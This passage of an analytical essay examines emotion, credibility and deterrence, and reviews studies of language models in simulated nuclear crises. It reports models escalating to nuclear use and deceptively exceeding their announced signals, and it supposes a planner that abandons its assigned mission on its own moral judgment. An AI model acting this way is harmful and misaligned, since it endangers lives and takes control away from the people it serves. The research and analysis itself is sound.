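Once the island is gone, a calm defender would get 0 from doing nothing and −30 from retaliating, so she does nothing. The challenger can foresee this, so he attacks whatever she has threatened. If she would be angry enough to get +20 from retaliating, he can foresee that she would retaliate, so he doesn't attack and she keeps the island without having to fight. In general, a threat like this is credible if carrying it out would bring the defender more satisfaction than harm.

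The defender's anger protects the island only if the challenger knows about it. If he thinks the chance that she is angry is q, he can expect 100(1 − q) − 50q from an attack, which is positive whenever q is below two thirds. A calm defender therefore has a reason to pretend to be angry.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on whether a display of anger makes a threat more believable. One player proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. Before the proposal, the second player sent a written demand with a short video of her face. When she demanded at least 70% of the money, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. People often reject offers below half, so proposers probably believed that threat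 even without an angry face.

The result supports Frank and Hirshleifer, at least for stakes of a dollar. But the second player was an actress sending prepared messages, so the experiment shows that looking angry can make a threat more believable without showing whether a person has to be angry to look it. Frank and Hirshleifer's theory requires that emotions usually be hard to fake. A machine could easily generate an angry face or letter, so an opponent would have little reason to take either seriously.

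Threats may also work through the recipient's emotions. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which announcing a threat can change behavior through beliefs and emotions, even where a standard analysis, like that of the calm defender above, predicts no effect.

### Revenge and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case of the game, because a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying someone else's. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that people nevertheless believe in retaliation because everyone recognizes the desire for revenge. On their account, revenge evolved partly because it deterred attackers, but the person who wants it is thinking about how good it will feel. They cite evidence that the prospect of retaliating activates reward centers in the brain. Some studies have found that most people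 feel worse afterward, but people decide whether to hit back based on the pleasure they expect.

They distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a measured, tit-for-tat response. Anger drives negative reciprocity, which is meant to improve the other side's behavior and leaves room for a settlement. Revenge comes from hatred, tends to be disproportionate, and aims at the enemy's suffering or destruction. Frank's angry defender could be doing either. A limited war requires negative reciprocity, while the threat of a second strike relies on revenge.

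This also helps explain why it is hard to protect an ally with nuclear threats. An attack on someone else's country may not arouse enough desire for revenge. McDermott and colleagues suggest this is one reason states station small groups of their own people on an ally's territory. These groups can't stop an invasion, but their deaths would commit their home country emotionally. If robots replaced them, the same invasion would kill nobody from home and probably provoke much less anger.

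I think McDermott and colleagues go too far when they call revenge the only truly credible basis for deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from a first strike but lose 10,000 if the other side retaliated. The strike is then a bad bet if the chance of retaliation is above 1%. A desire for revenge could easily make retaliation that likely, but so could a confused officer, a standing order that nobody cancels or a faulty computer. Schelling relied on risks of this kind in his account of nuclear threats that leave "something to chance".

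Deliberately seeming angry is also less reliable than the theory might suggest. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was obsessed with communism and might do anything when angry. He called this his madman theory, but it doesn't appear to have worked.

### Binding a machine to retaliate

In the island game, the defender could get the benefit of anger without feeling it by installing a program that retaliates against any attack. McDermott and colleagues partly concede that a policymaker need not be hateful if the policy itself is guaranteed, automatic, irreversible and disproportionate, though they think human psychology makes such arrangements unnecessary.

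The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe it in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't communicate with the leadership, it gave the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. A person still had to decide, perhaps one with a strong desire for revenge.

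A fully automatic system would be more firmly committed, but only if it didn't reconsider. A planner clever enough to reassess the situation after an attack would compare 0 with −30, as the calm defender does, and do nothing. Its designers would have to make retaliation part of its aim or prevent it from reconsidering, so a very simple machine may be the most convincing one for this job.

The opponent would also need to verify that the published code is the code actually running, that it controls real weapons, and that nobody can override it. The defender would like to be thought bound by the program while keeping a secret way out, which is Fearon's problem of private information again. Showing an opponent how the system works could also help him disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear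 command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

#### Do people believe automated threats?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin warns NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. People then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In some versions Putin would order the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the attack.

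In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat. Automation made the explicit threat more believable, raising the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share of people who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. But people thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely.

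That experiment used strong wording, saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more believable, but it no longer made people significantly more willing to back down.

They then put the milder wording to 117 members of the British Parliament:

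| Threat | Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon | Opposition to crossing Putin's line, on a 7-point scale | Estimated chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 34.3% | 2.5 | Not asked |
| Explicit, Putin decides | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automatic | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change what the politicians believed would happen or how likely they thought an accident was, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

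The experiments suggest that people take a threat from a machine at least as seriously as the same threat from a human leader. They don't compare a machine with an angry leader, so they can't show how much anger would have added. They also make verification easy, because every participant read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and that the automatic system was on. A real government might never get such confirmation, and might not trust it if it did.

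### Fear in 1962

Emotions can also keep people from carrying out threats. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both faced pressure to act, and both held back. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on a rope with a knot in it, and the harder they pulled, the tighter it would get. Kennedy said that even winning a nuclear war would leave "ashes in our mouths". Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne thinks that contemplating nuclear war made leaders on all sides of the Cold War less adventurous, though he adds that close calls showed how uncertain this restraint was.

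In Fearon's model, the fear of nuclear war is simply a very high cost of fighting. If war costs each side $20, a side will reject any split that gives it less than $30. If war costs each side $1,000, both should prefer any split to fighting. A machine could include the same cost in its plans. Suppose that pressing on in a crisis has a 95% chance of gaining 50 and a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war. If the machine counts the war as a loss of 10,000, pressing on is worth about −450 and it stops. If it counts the war as a loss of 500, pressing on is worth about +22 and it continues. A machine doesn't need to feel dread to be cautious, but somebody has to choose that number or train the machine in a way that produces a sensible one. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so nobody can check the number against experience.

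Fear may have helped in another way, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could each guess that the other felt it too. Khrushchev could imagine how Kennedy felt about losing Washington without a theory of American decision-making. A leader facing a machine would have to find out how much it valued its side's cities, and the machine's owners might have reasons to mislead him.

But according to McDermott and colleagues, the same danger did not restrain the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, who intended to launch a suicidal nuclear attack on the United States if the Soviet Union gave him authority over the missiles. So human emotions don't guarantee caution about nuclear war. If Castro had been in Khrushchev's place, a calm machine with a heavy penalty for nuclear war might have made much better decisions.

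### Petrov and the computers of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the report was a computer error and didn't pass it on as a real attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that if he had, the Soviet leadership might have retaliated at once.

People often tell this story to show why a human should make the decision. It is weaker evidence that fear restrains people. Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, and that he wouldn't have expected the United States to start a nuclear war with so few. A machine could make the same inference if its designers had given it some idea of what a real first strike looks like. Petrov's freedom to doubt the warning protected the world. Binding a program to retaliate removes that freedom. This makes the threat credible, because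 an opponent would have less reason to fear a program that could dismiss a warning, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

Fear also pushed in the other direction that year. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials selected data for it that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the alarm over Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness. VRYAN presumably felt nothing, but its estimates reflected the fears of the people who chose its data, so emotion still influenced the Soviet decision.

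### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where its opponent had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such restraint partly to a nuclear taboo, which she defines as "a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz). People expect terrible consequences if someone breaks it. Others, such as T. V. Paul, prefer to call it a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. Scholars also disagree about how strong the norm is today.

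Some of this restraint is calculation. A state that used a nuclear weapon could face sanctions, lose its standing and drive other countries to unite against it. A machine could predict these consequences, but they depend on other people being horrified, and leaders may refrain because they are horrified themselves. As Payne points out, there is no obvious ethical difference between a small nuclear bomb and a conventional raid with the same explosive power, but using the bomb would be a momentous decision. A machine that compared only the physical damage would treat the two alike unless it learned the distinction from people or was given it as a rule.

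Knowing about the nuclear taboo might not be enough to restrain a machine. The language models in *AI Arms and Influence* had presumably read a lot about it, and they still escalated. A machine that only expects others to feel horror may decide in a crisis that using nuclear weapons is worth it, while a person who feels that horror may refuse to consider it. An engineer could get the same refusal by forbidding the machine to use nuclear weapons first, but an opponent who knew about the rule could exploit it. The human taboo is useful partly because nobody is sure when people would break it.

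### When anger makes things worse

The anger that protects the island in the game can also start a war that nobody would otherwise want. Fearon assumes that states don't enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose instead that each of his two states would get $25 worth of satisfaction from hurting the other. War is then worth

$50 − $20 + $25 = $55

to each of them. Both now need at least $55 of the $100, so there is no longer any deal that they would both accept. They would need neither private information nor a broken promise to end up fighting.

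Something like this may have happened between the United States and Spain in 1898. McKinley was looking for a peaceful solution, and buying Cuba would have been one. Then the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor. Americans had no direct evidence that Spain had done it, but many already saw Spain as an enemy, and the outrage helped bring about the war. McKinley later blamed "the inflamed state of public opinion" and a Congress that he couldn't hold back. American trade and investment in Cuba mattered too, so the case doesn't show that anger alone would have caused the war.

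Humiliation can have a similar effect without any recent attack. McDermott and colleagues argue that people seek revenge for benefits they think others have unfairly withheld, including status. Their example is Hitler, who presented the war to Germans as a way to regain the position the Allies had taken from them. This fits Lebow's finding that standing was a motive in most of the wars he counted. A threat can therefore backfire, because the target may see giving in as another humiliation.

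In a study of the Arab–Israeli conflict, Eran Halperin and others found that making people angry increased their support for compromise in negotiations, while making them feel hatred reduced it. McDermott and colleagues explain that an angry person still thinks the other side can change. If they are right, anger sometimes helps to end a dispute, and a negotiator without any hostile emotions would lack that help.

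### What a machine could replace

Engineers could write most of these emotions into a machine's payoffs. They could give it 50 points for retaliating, subtract 10,000 for a nuclear war, and subtract more for being the first to use a nuclear weapon. In the island game, a machine with these payoffs would choose as an angry, frightened and scrupulous person would. It might do better in some respects, since it wouldn't start a war over an accidental explosion unless its designers had built it to react that way.

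It would be harder to make the numbers change at the right time. Human anger grows after an injury and often fades when the offender admits the wrong, which makes it possible to stop fighting. A machine that still got 50 points for retaliating after an apology would keep a quarrel going for no reason. Its designers could write a rule about apologies, but they would have to say what counts as one, and whether a secret offer to withdraw some missiles is enough. A language model could probably recognize an apology better than any such rule, but it would still need a reason to act on it.

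Opponents would have to learn to read the machine as well. They already have a rough idea of what makes a person angry or afraid, and can often see it happening. With a machine, they would need inspections, a record of past behavior, or a promise from a government that has reasons to lie. This is a serious disadvantage for a system whose job is to make threats, but it doesn't mean the machine needs feelings, because states could reduce the disadvantage over time by showing each other how their systems behave.

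The defender protects the island because it is worth 100 to her. All the other numbers in the game affect how she protects it, and a machine could use them as well as a person could. Neither the calm defender nor the angry one would do anything if the island were worth nothing to her, and skill in making threats would not give her a reason to want it.

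## How language models behave in simulated crises

In a simulated crisis, a researcher gives a language model a country to lead and tells it what the country stands to lose. This gives the model an aim, and its choices show how well it pursues that aim. They may also show whether anything else influences it, such as pride or a horror of nuclear war. Payne ran the best-known simulation of this kind and published the results in February 2026 in *AI Arms and Influence*.

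### The nuclear crisis game

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the countries loosely on the early Cold War. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

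On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an actual action. The action didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see. The eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, had negative numbers. A return to the starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher number generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was bigger. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won.

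The program also created accidents by sometimes replacing a model's chosen action with one up to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5 to 15% when the model chose an action at 125 or above, where the nuclear options begin. Only that model was told. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne invited the models, in their prompts, to consider revealing accidents, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended.

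### Signaling, threats and use

Payne distinguishes four nuclear levels:

| Level | Meaning | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling (125 or higher) | Alerts, warnings and demonstrations | By at least one side in every game, by both in 95% |
| Tactical use (450 or higher) | A nuclear strike on a military target | 95% of games |
| Strategic threat (850 or higher) | A threat to destroy major cities | 76% of games |
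| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | An attack on the capital and population centers | Three times, once by choice |

Press reports mix up two different results, perhaps because both are 95%. The figure refers to nuclear signaling in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but to threats of nuclear strikes in the article's first sentence. It refers to the use of nuclear weapons in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*.

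The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. It counts every choice at or above 450, and a threat against cities has a higher number than a strike on a military target, so a game could count as one with nuclear use even if nobody fired a weapon. An accident could also turn a threat against enemy forces, at 350, into a strike at 450.

Nor did the models choose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or anything worse in at most 11% of its actions. A low rate per decision adds up over a long game. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent chance p of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

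1 − (1 − p)³¹

This is about 95% when p is 9%, and about 47% when p is 2%. Real decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but the formula shows why a rate per game looks much more alarming than a rate per decision.

All-out nuclear war was rarer than some headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* counts three strategic strikes by the models. Gemini chose one of them by the fourth turn of a game in which it had read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) and a series of tactical strikes (725), and accidents escalated each choice to a strategic strike (1,000). The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only increase escalation and that Payne included them in the models' totals.

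No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of actions).

Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear moves. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at any nuclear level. After tactical use or worse, they did so 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gave 25% as the figure for tactical use, and Axios repeated it. Judging whether nuclear moves deterred opponents would also require the de-escalation rate after non-nuclear moves.

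### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly signaled restraint and acted on it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further. When it played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. With a deadline, it escalated to the tactical nuclear level in every game. In a contest over mineral deposits, for example, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical strike and won.

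Payne's win rates for GPT-5.2, 0% without a deadline and 75% with one, come from only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference and the model's six wins fell at random among those games, all six would come in the deadline games about 3% of the time. So the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Its cause is also uncertain, because the deadline games used different stories. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike story in which the program didn't enforce the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

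A player with no feelings could change in the same way. If the game has no fixed end, a player who is behind may recover later, but one who is still behind on the last turn is certain to lose by showing restraint. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had studied how models respond to time horizons in a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the match ends with probability p.

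Suppose a player's opponent cooperates until someone cheats and then cheats forever. Ignoring the cap of 30 rounds, a match lasts 1/p rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates can expect 3/p points. One who always cheats gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is better if

3/p > 5 + (1 − p)/p

which simplifies to p < 1/2. Payne and Alloui-Cros set p at 10%, 25% or 75%, so against this opponent it paid to cooperate at the two lower settings but not at the highest.

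Researchers ran seven tournaments in which language models played each other and well-known fixed strategies. The strategies that scored best had more copies in the next phase. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. They were almost never eliminated, and they often reasoned about how soon the match would end and what their opponent was likely to do. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's kept cooperating even where this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's model was the most forgiving.

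Payne sees the same personalities in the nuclear game. This fits GPT-5.2 well when there are no deadlines, but it fits Claude poorly, because the older version forgave readily and the newer one escalated relentlessly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that such traits are fixed. The researchers multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the best strategy, but it changed how frequently five newer models cooperated, often in opposite directions. At the smallest stakes, all five cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative.

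### Why the nuclear taboo was weak

Payne found little sign of horror at nuclear use in the models' writing. All of them treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a serious step, but Claude and Gemini usually discussed it as just another way to apply pressure. For these two, the main threshold was the destruction of cities.

He offers two explanations. One is that the models can reason about nuclear war without the dread that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. The other is that the human record is too short to show how strong the taboo is. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and no crisis between great powers has ended in their use. If people would also break the taboo under enough pressure, they and the models may differ less than they seem to. Zhao, a researcher quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suggests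 that the problem may go beyond missing emotion, because models may not understand stakes as people do.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) bears on the idea that restraint requires fear. In its experiment, nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, so a launch always won. The prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese.

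Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, and varied this separately from the language of the prompt. These are the launch rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and lost lives. In 30 English runs without the added instruction, it launched in 1 of the 13 that contained moral words and 11 of the 17 that didn't.

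Fear of retaliation can't explain this restraint, since nobody could retaliate. The model seems to have learned something of the taboo from text, and it shows this more in some languages than in others. This counts against Payne's first explanation, at least as a claim about all language models. But the moral words may accompany the decision without causing it. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so training on text about the taboo is not enough to produce restraint.

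The texts that models learn from may push them toward escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials usually keep their doubts private. Training on this material would give a model more examples of threats than of reasons for holding back.

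#### Training on human feedback

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback. If people give higher ratings to answers that avoid aggression, a model may come to value de-escalation even in a game where de-escalating makes it lose. Deadlines could override this preference without removing it. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and when it ordered tactical strikes, it described them as limited to military targets.

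Anthropic and Google also train their models on human preferences, yet Claude and Gemini were much more aggressive than OpenAI's model when there was no deadline. Payne accepts that he can't prove his hypothesis about this training without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. Comparing a single model before and after the training would help test it. An earlier war-game study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models it tested escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one of the five had not had this training, but a comparison between different models can't isolate its effect.

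### Pride in the prompt

The models' output in Payne's game referred a great deal to reputation and to not looking weak. Payne had written these concerns into the prompts, so the output does not show that the models had absorbed the human wish for esteem. His profile of President Alpha describes a leader who worries about appearing weak and is "image-conscious". Premier Beta's main concerns are the prestige of his state, his ideology and his personal legacy.

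The stories added similar concerns. In one, allies will desert a leader who backs down. In another, a declining power is told that appearing weak will speed up its decline. Payne quotes Claude as saying that a retreat would end "my personal legacy and the state's global dominance", but both concerns were already in its instructions. Gemini presented its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the profile of Premier Beta describes him as unpredictable and given to bravado.

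Payne expected this objection and replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, and that identical prompts produced very different behavior. This is good evidence that the prompts didn't determine everything, but it doesn't show where the talk of honor came from, because every model received the same profiles.

The rules also favored escalation. A model that conceded would normally lose territory to any opponent that didn't, and territory decided who won. In Claude's game against itself, one side was down by 3.95 points and close to losing outright. It threatened the enemy's cities (850) while the other side only threatened its forces (350), and it went on to win by 5 points. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' armies, but deaths didn't affect who won. The models weren't shown the numbers, but they were shown how each turn had changed the balance of territory.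 Refusing every concession was reasonable for a player who wanted to win, so pride isn't needed to explain it.

The simulations still provide evidence of skill. The game allowed deception, but Payne didn't tell the models how to use it. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the escalation scale, where the nuclear options begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had records showing this pattern but failed to adjust to it. Claude was also the best of the three models at predicting its opponents. But it used these abilities to win a contest that Payne had set, on behalf of a leader whose concerns Payne had written.

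### Later games with different designs

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson removed the assigned aim from a simulated crisis. Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. They set their own agendas and could make any move they could describe. They found ways out of the crisis, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

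League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games may come from the objectives the models are given rather than from their dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's game, theirs let players make up their own moves. But within their experiment, assigning an aim produced the clearest change, while better weapons alone had no such effect. The models could still have a bias toward coercion, learned from text, that appears only once they have something to win.

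In another 2026 study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used single questions. They asked eight models to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use, in each of 76 crises. They varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

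GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behavior depended heavily on the task:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an action in a single crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win territory over up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Win territory before time runs out | 100% of games |
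| Touchent | Win a board game against an enemy that can't retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the version |

These rates measure different things, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Payne's figures also count threats above the tactical level. Even so, it is hard to tell from this table whether GPT-5.2 has a nuclear taboo. It nearly always launched when told in its instructions that its leaders expected it to win and that a launch was safe, but it hardly ever recommended nuclear use when it was only giving advice.

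Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, so a single answer is a poor guide to what a model would recommend if asked again. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised this rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

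### Comparisons with human players

None of these studies had people play the same game as the models. The closest comparison is a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were very sensitive to changes in the scenario. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used much older models. Its game also had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so it can't show how models and experts compare at the nuclear threshold.

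The usual reference for how people behave in war games is a 2018 study by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who examined declassified records of 26 games played by American officials and experts. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. This looks very different from Payne's 95%, but those players had colleagues in the room and careers to think about, and no hidden rule gave them territory for choosing the more violent option.

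Human players aren't always so restrained, and some launched nuclear attacks in the war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. League and Dawson add that games, unlike real crises, give human players a strong bias toward action. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not people. They are right, but a claim that models lack a human restraint is also about people, so it needs human data from the same game.

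### What a better experiment would vary

A more decisive experiment would delete every mention of prestige, legacy and looking weak from the profiles in half of the games. If the models' output in those games no longer referred to honor, the references came from the prompt. If it still did, the models probably learned them from human writing.

The researchers would also need rules under which a concession sometimes pays. They could tell each model that its score is

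S = T − kD

where T is the territory it gains, D is the damage to its own country, and k sets how much the damage counts. Suppose a concession would cost 2 points of territory. A tactical strike would gain 3 but carry a 75% chance of retaliation that does 10 points of damage. The concession then scores −2 and the strike is worth 3 − 7.5k on average, so the concession is better once k is above two thirds.

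A model that conceded above that point and fought below it would be calculating. One that still refused to concede when k was 2 might be protecting its reputation for later, so the researchers should make the concession secret and put it on the last turn. They could then distinguish pride from calculation, which wasn't possible with the records of the Vietnam War. If a model refused on that turn and its profile didn't include anything about prestige, the refusal would be good evidence of something like pride.

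Researchers could test Payne's idea about missing fear with activation steering. They would steer a model toward fear while it played, then compare the effect with steering by random patterns of the same strength. If the taboo depends on fear, the model steered toward fear should use nuclear weapons less often, and this drop should be larger than any drop in conventional attacks. Otherwise, the steering may only have made the model more cautious in general. In the first-strike scenario, where waiting looks dangerous, fear could instead make nuclear use more likely.

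Each version would need many runs because the models often change their answers, and the same stories should be run with and without deadlines. People with experience of government should then play under the same profiles, rules and time limits. If they also used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the game's design would be the likely cause, and a lack of fear would not be needed to explain the models' choices.

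## What it would mean for a machine to originate an aim

In the crisis games, the models mostly pursued aims that a researcher had given them. A machine that originated an aim would come to pursue something nobody had specified. This could mean several things, and a system could do some of them without the others.

### One shipping lane, four senses

Suppose a navy tells a planning system to keep a shipping lane open. The system might decide to station tugs at the narrowest point, because one broken-down tanker could block all the traffic there. The system chose this subgoal without anyone mentioning tugs, and it would drop the subgoal if the tankers began to bring their own.

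Training might also give the system a final aim that nobody specified. Perhaps, in every training exercise, the lane was open exactly when many ships were passing through it, and the system learned to keep ships passing through. The navy finds this out after the war, when a shorter route reopens. The lane no longer matters to anyone, but the system keeps sending ships down it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

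Or the system might begin with the navy's aim and give it up after thinking about it. It might work out that the open lane allows the government to continue a war that is killing thousands of people, judge this worse than a closed lane, and stop trying to keep the lane open. This would count as revision because the system compares the aim with something else it values and then pursues something different. It would not count if the navy changed the system's settings, or if the system found a better way to keep the lane open.

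Finally, success might matter to the system itself. If the lane closes, a tanker captain may lose her wages and a town may run out of heating oil, while the system gets a lower score. The system has a stake in keeping the lane open only if a lower score is bad for it.

These abilities can exist separately. A dog has a stake in being fed but presumably never reconsiders whether to want food. The planner might abandon its mission on moral grounds without having anything to lose either way. Payne's "autonomous" agent, which forms subordinate motivations while doing its job, may only be choosing subgoals.

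### Nobody chose their drives

People don't choose their drives. Natural selection produced hunger, the fear of drowning and the dislike of being laughed at, yet we still consider a hungry man's wish for dinner his own. If an aim can come from outside a person and still be his, then the fact that a machine's aim came from its users or the engineers who trained it can't by itself stop the aim from being the machine's. This removes a common reason for denying that a machine could have aims of its own, but it doesn't show that any machine has them.

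The engineers had a purpose in mind, whereas natural selection intends nothing, but this difference does not by itself show that the machine is only carrying out their plan. Parents may also set out to raise a daughter who loves her country, and if they succeed, her patriotism is no less hers because they intended it.

A better reply is that hunger keeps an animal alive, while an open lane benefits the tankers' owners and does nothing for the planner. Evolved drives such as hunger and fear do usually serve the animal that has them, but a drive can be an animal's own without serving it. Natural selection favors whatever spreads genes, which isn't always good for the individual. A honeybee's urge to defend the hive by stinging a bear is its own, even though the bee usually dies from stinging.

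Some motives of machines might also pass this test. Developers tend to keep models that people like, so a model's tendency to please people helps keep it running. Someone could answer that running is not good for the model, because nothing is good or bad for it. That may be right, but then the argument is about whether the machine has a stake. The reply gives us a reason to doubt that the planner has a stake in the lane, but not that it could acquire a new aim or revise an old one.

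Another good reply is that people can reflect on their drives and reject them, an ability Payne attributed to human consciousness in Defence in Depth. Monks give up sex, and some hunger strikers refuse food until they die. A planner that could only keep the lane open would be unable to reject its aim in this way.

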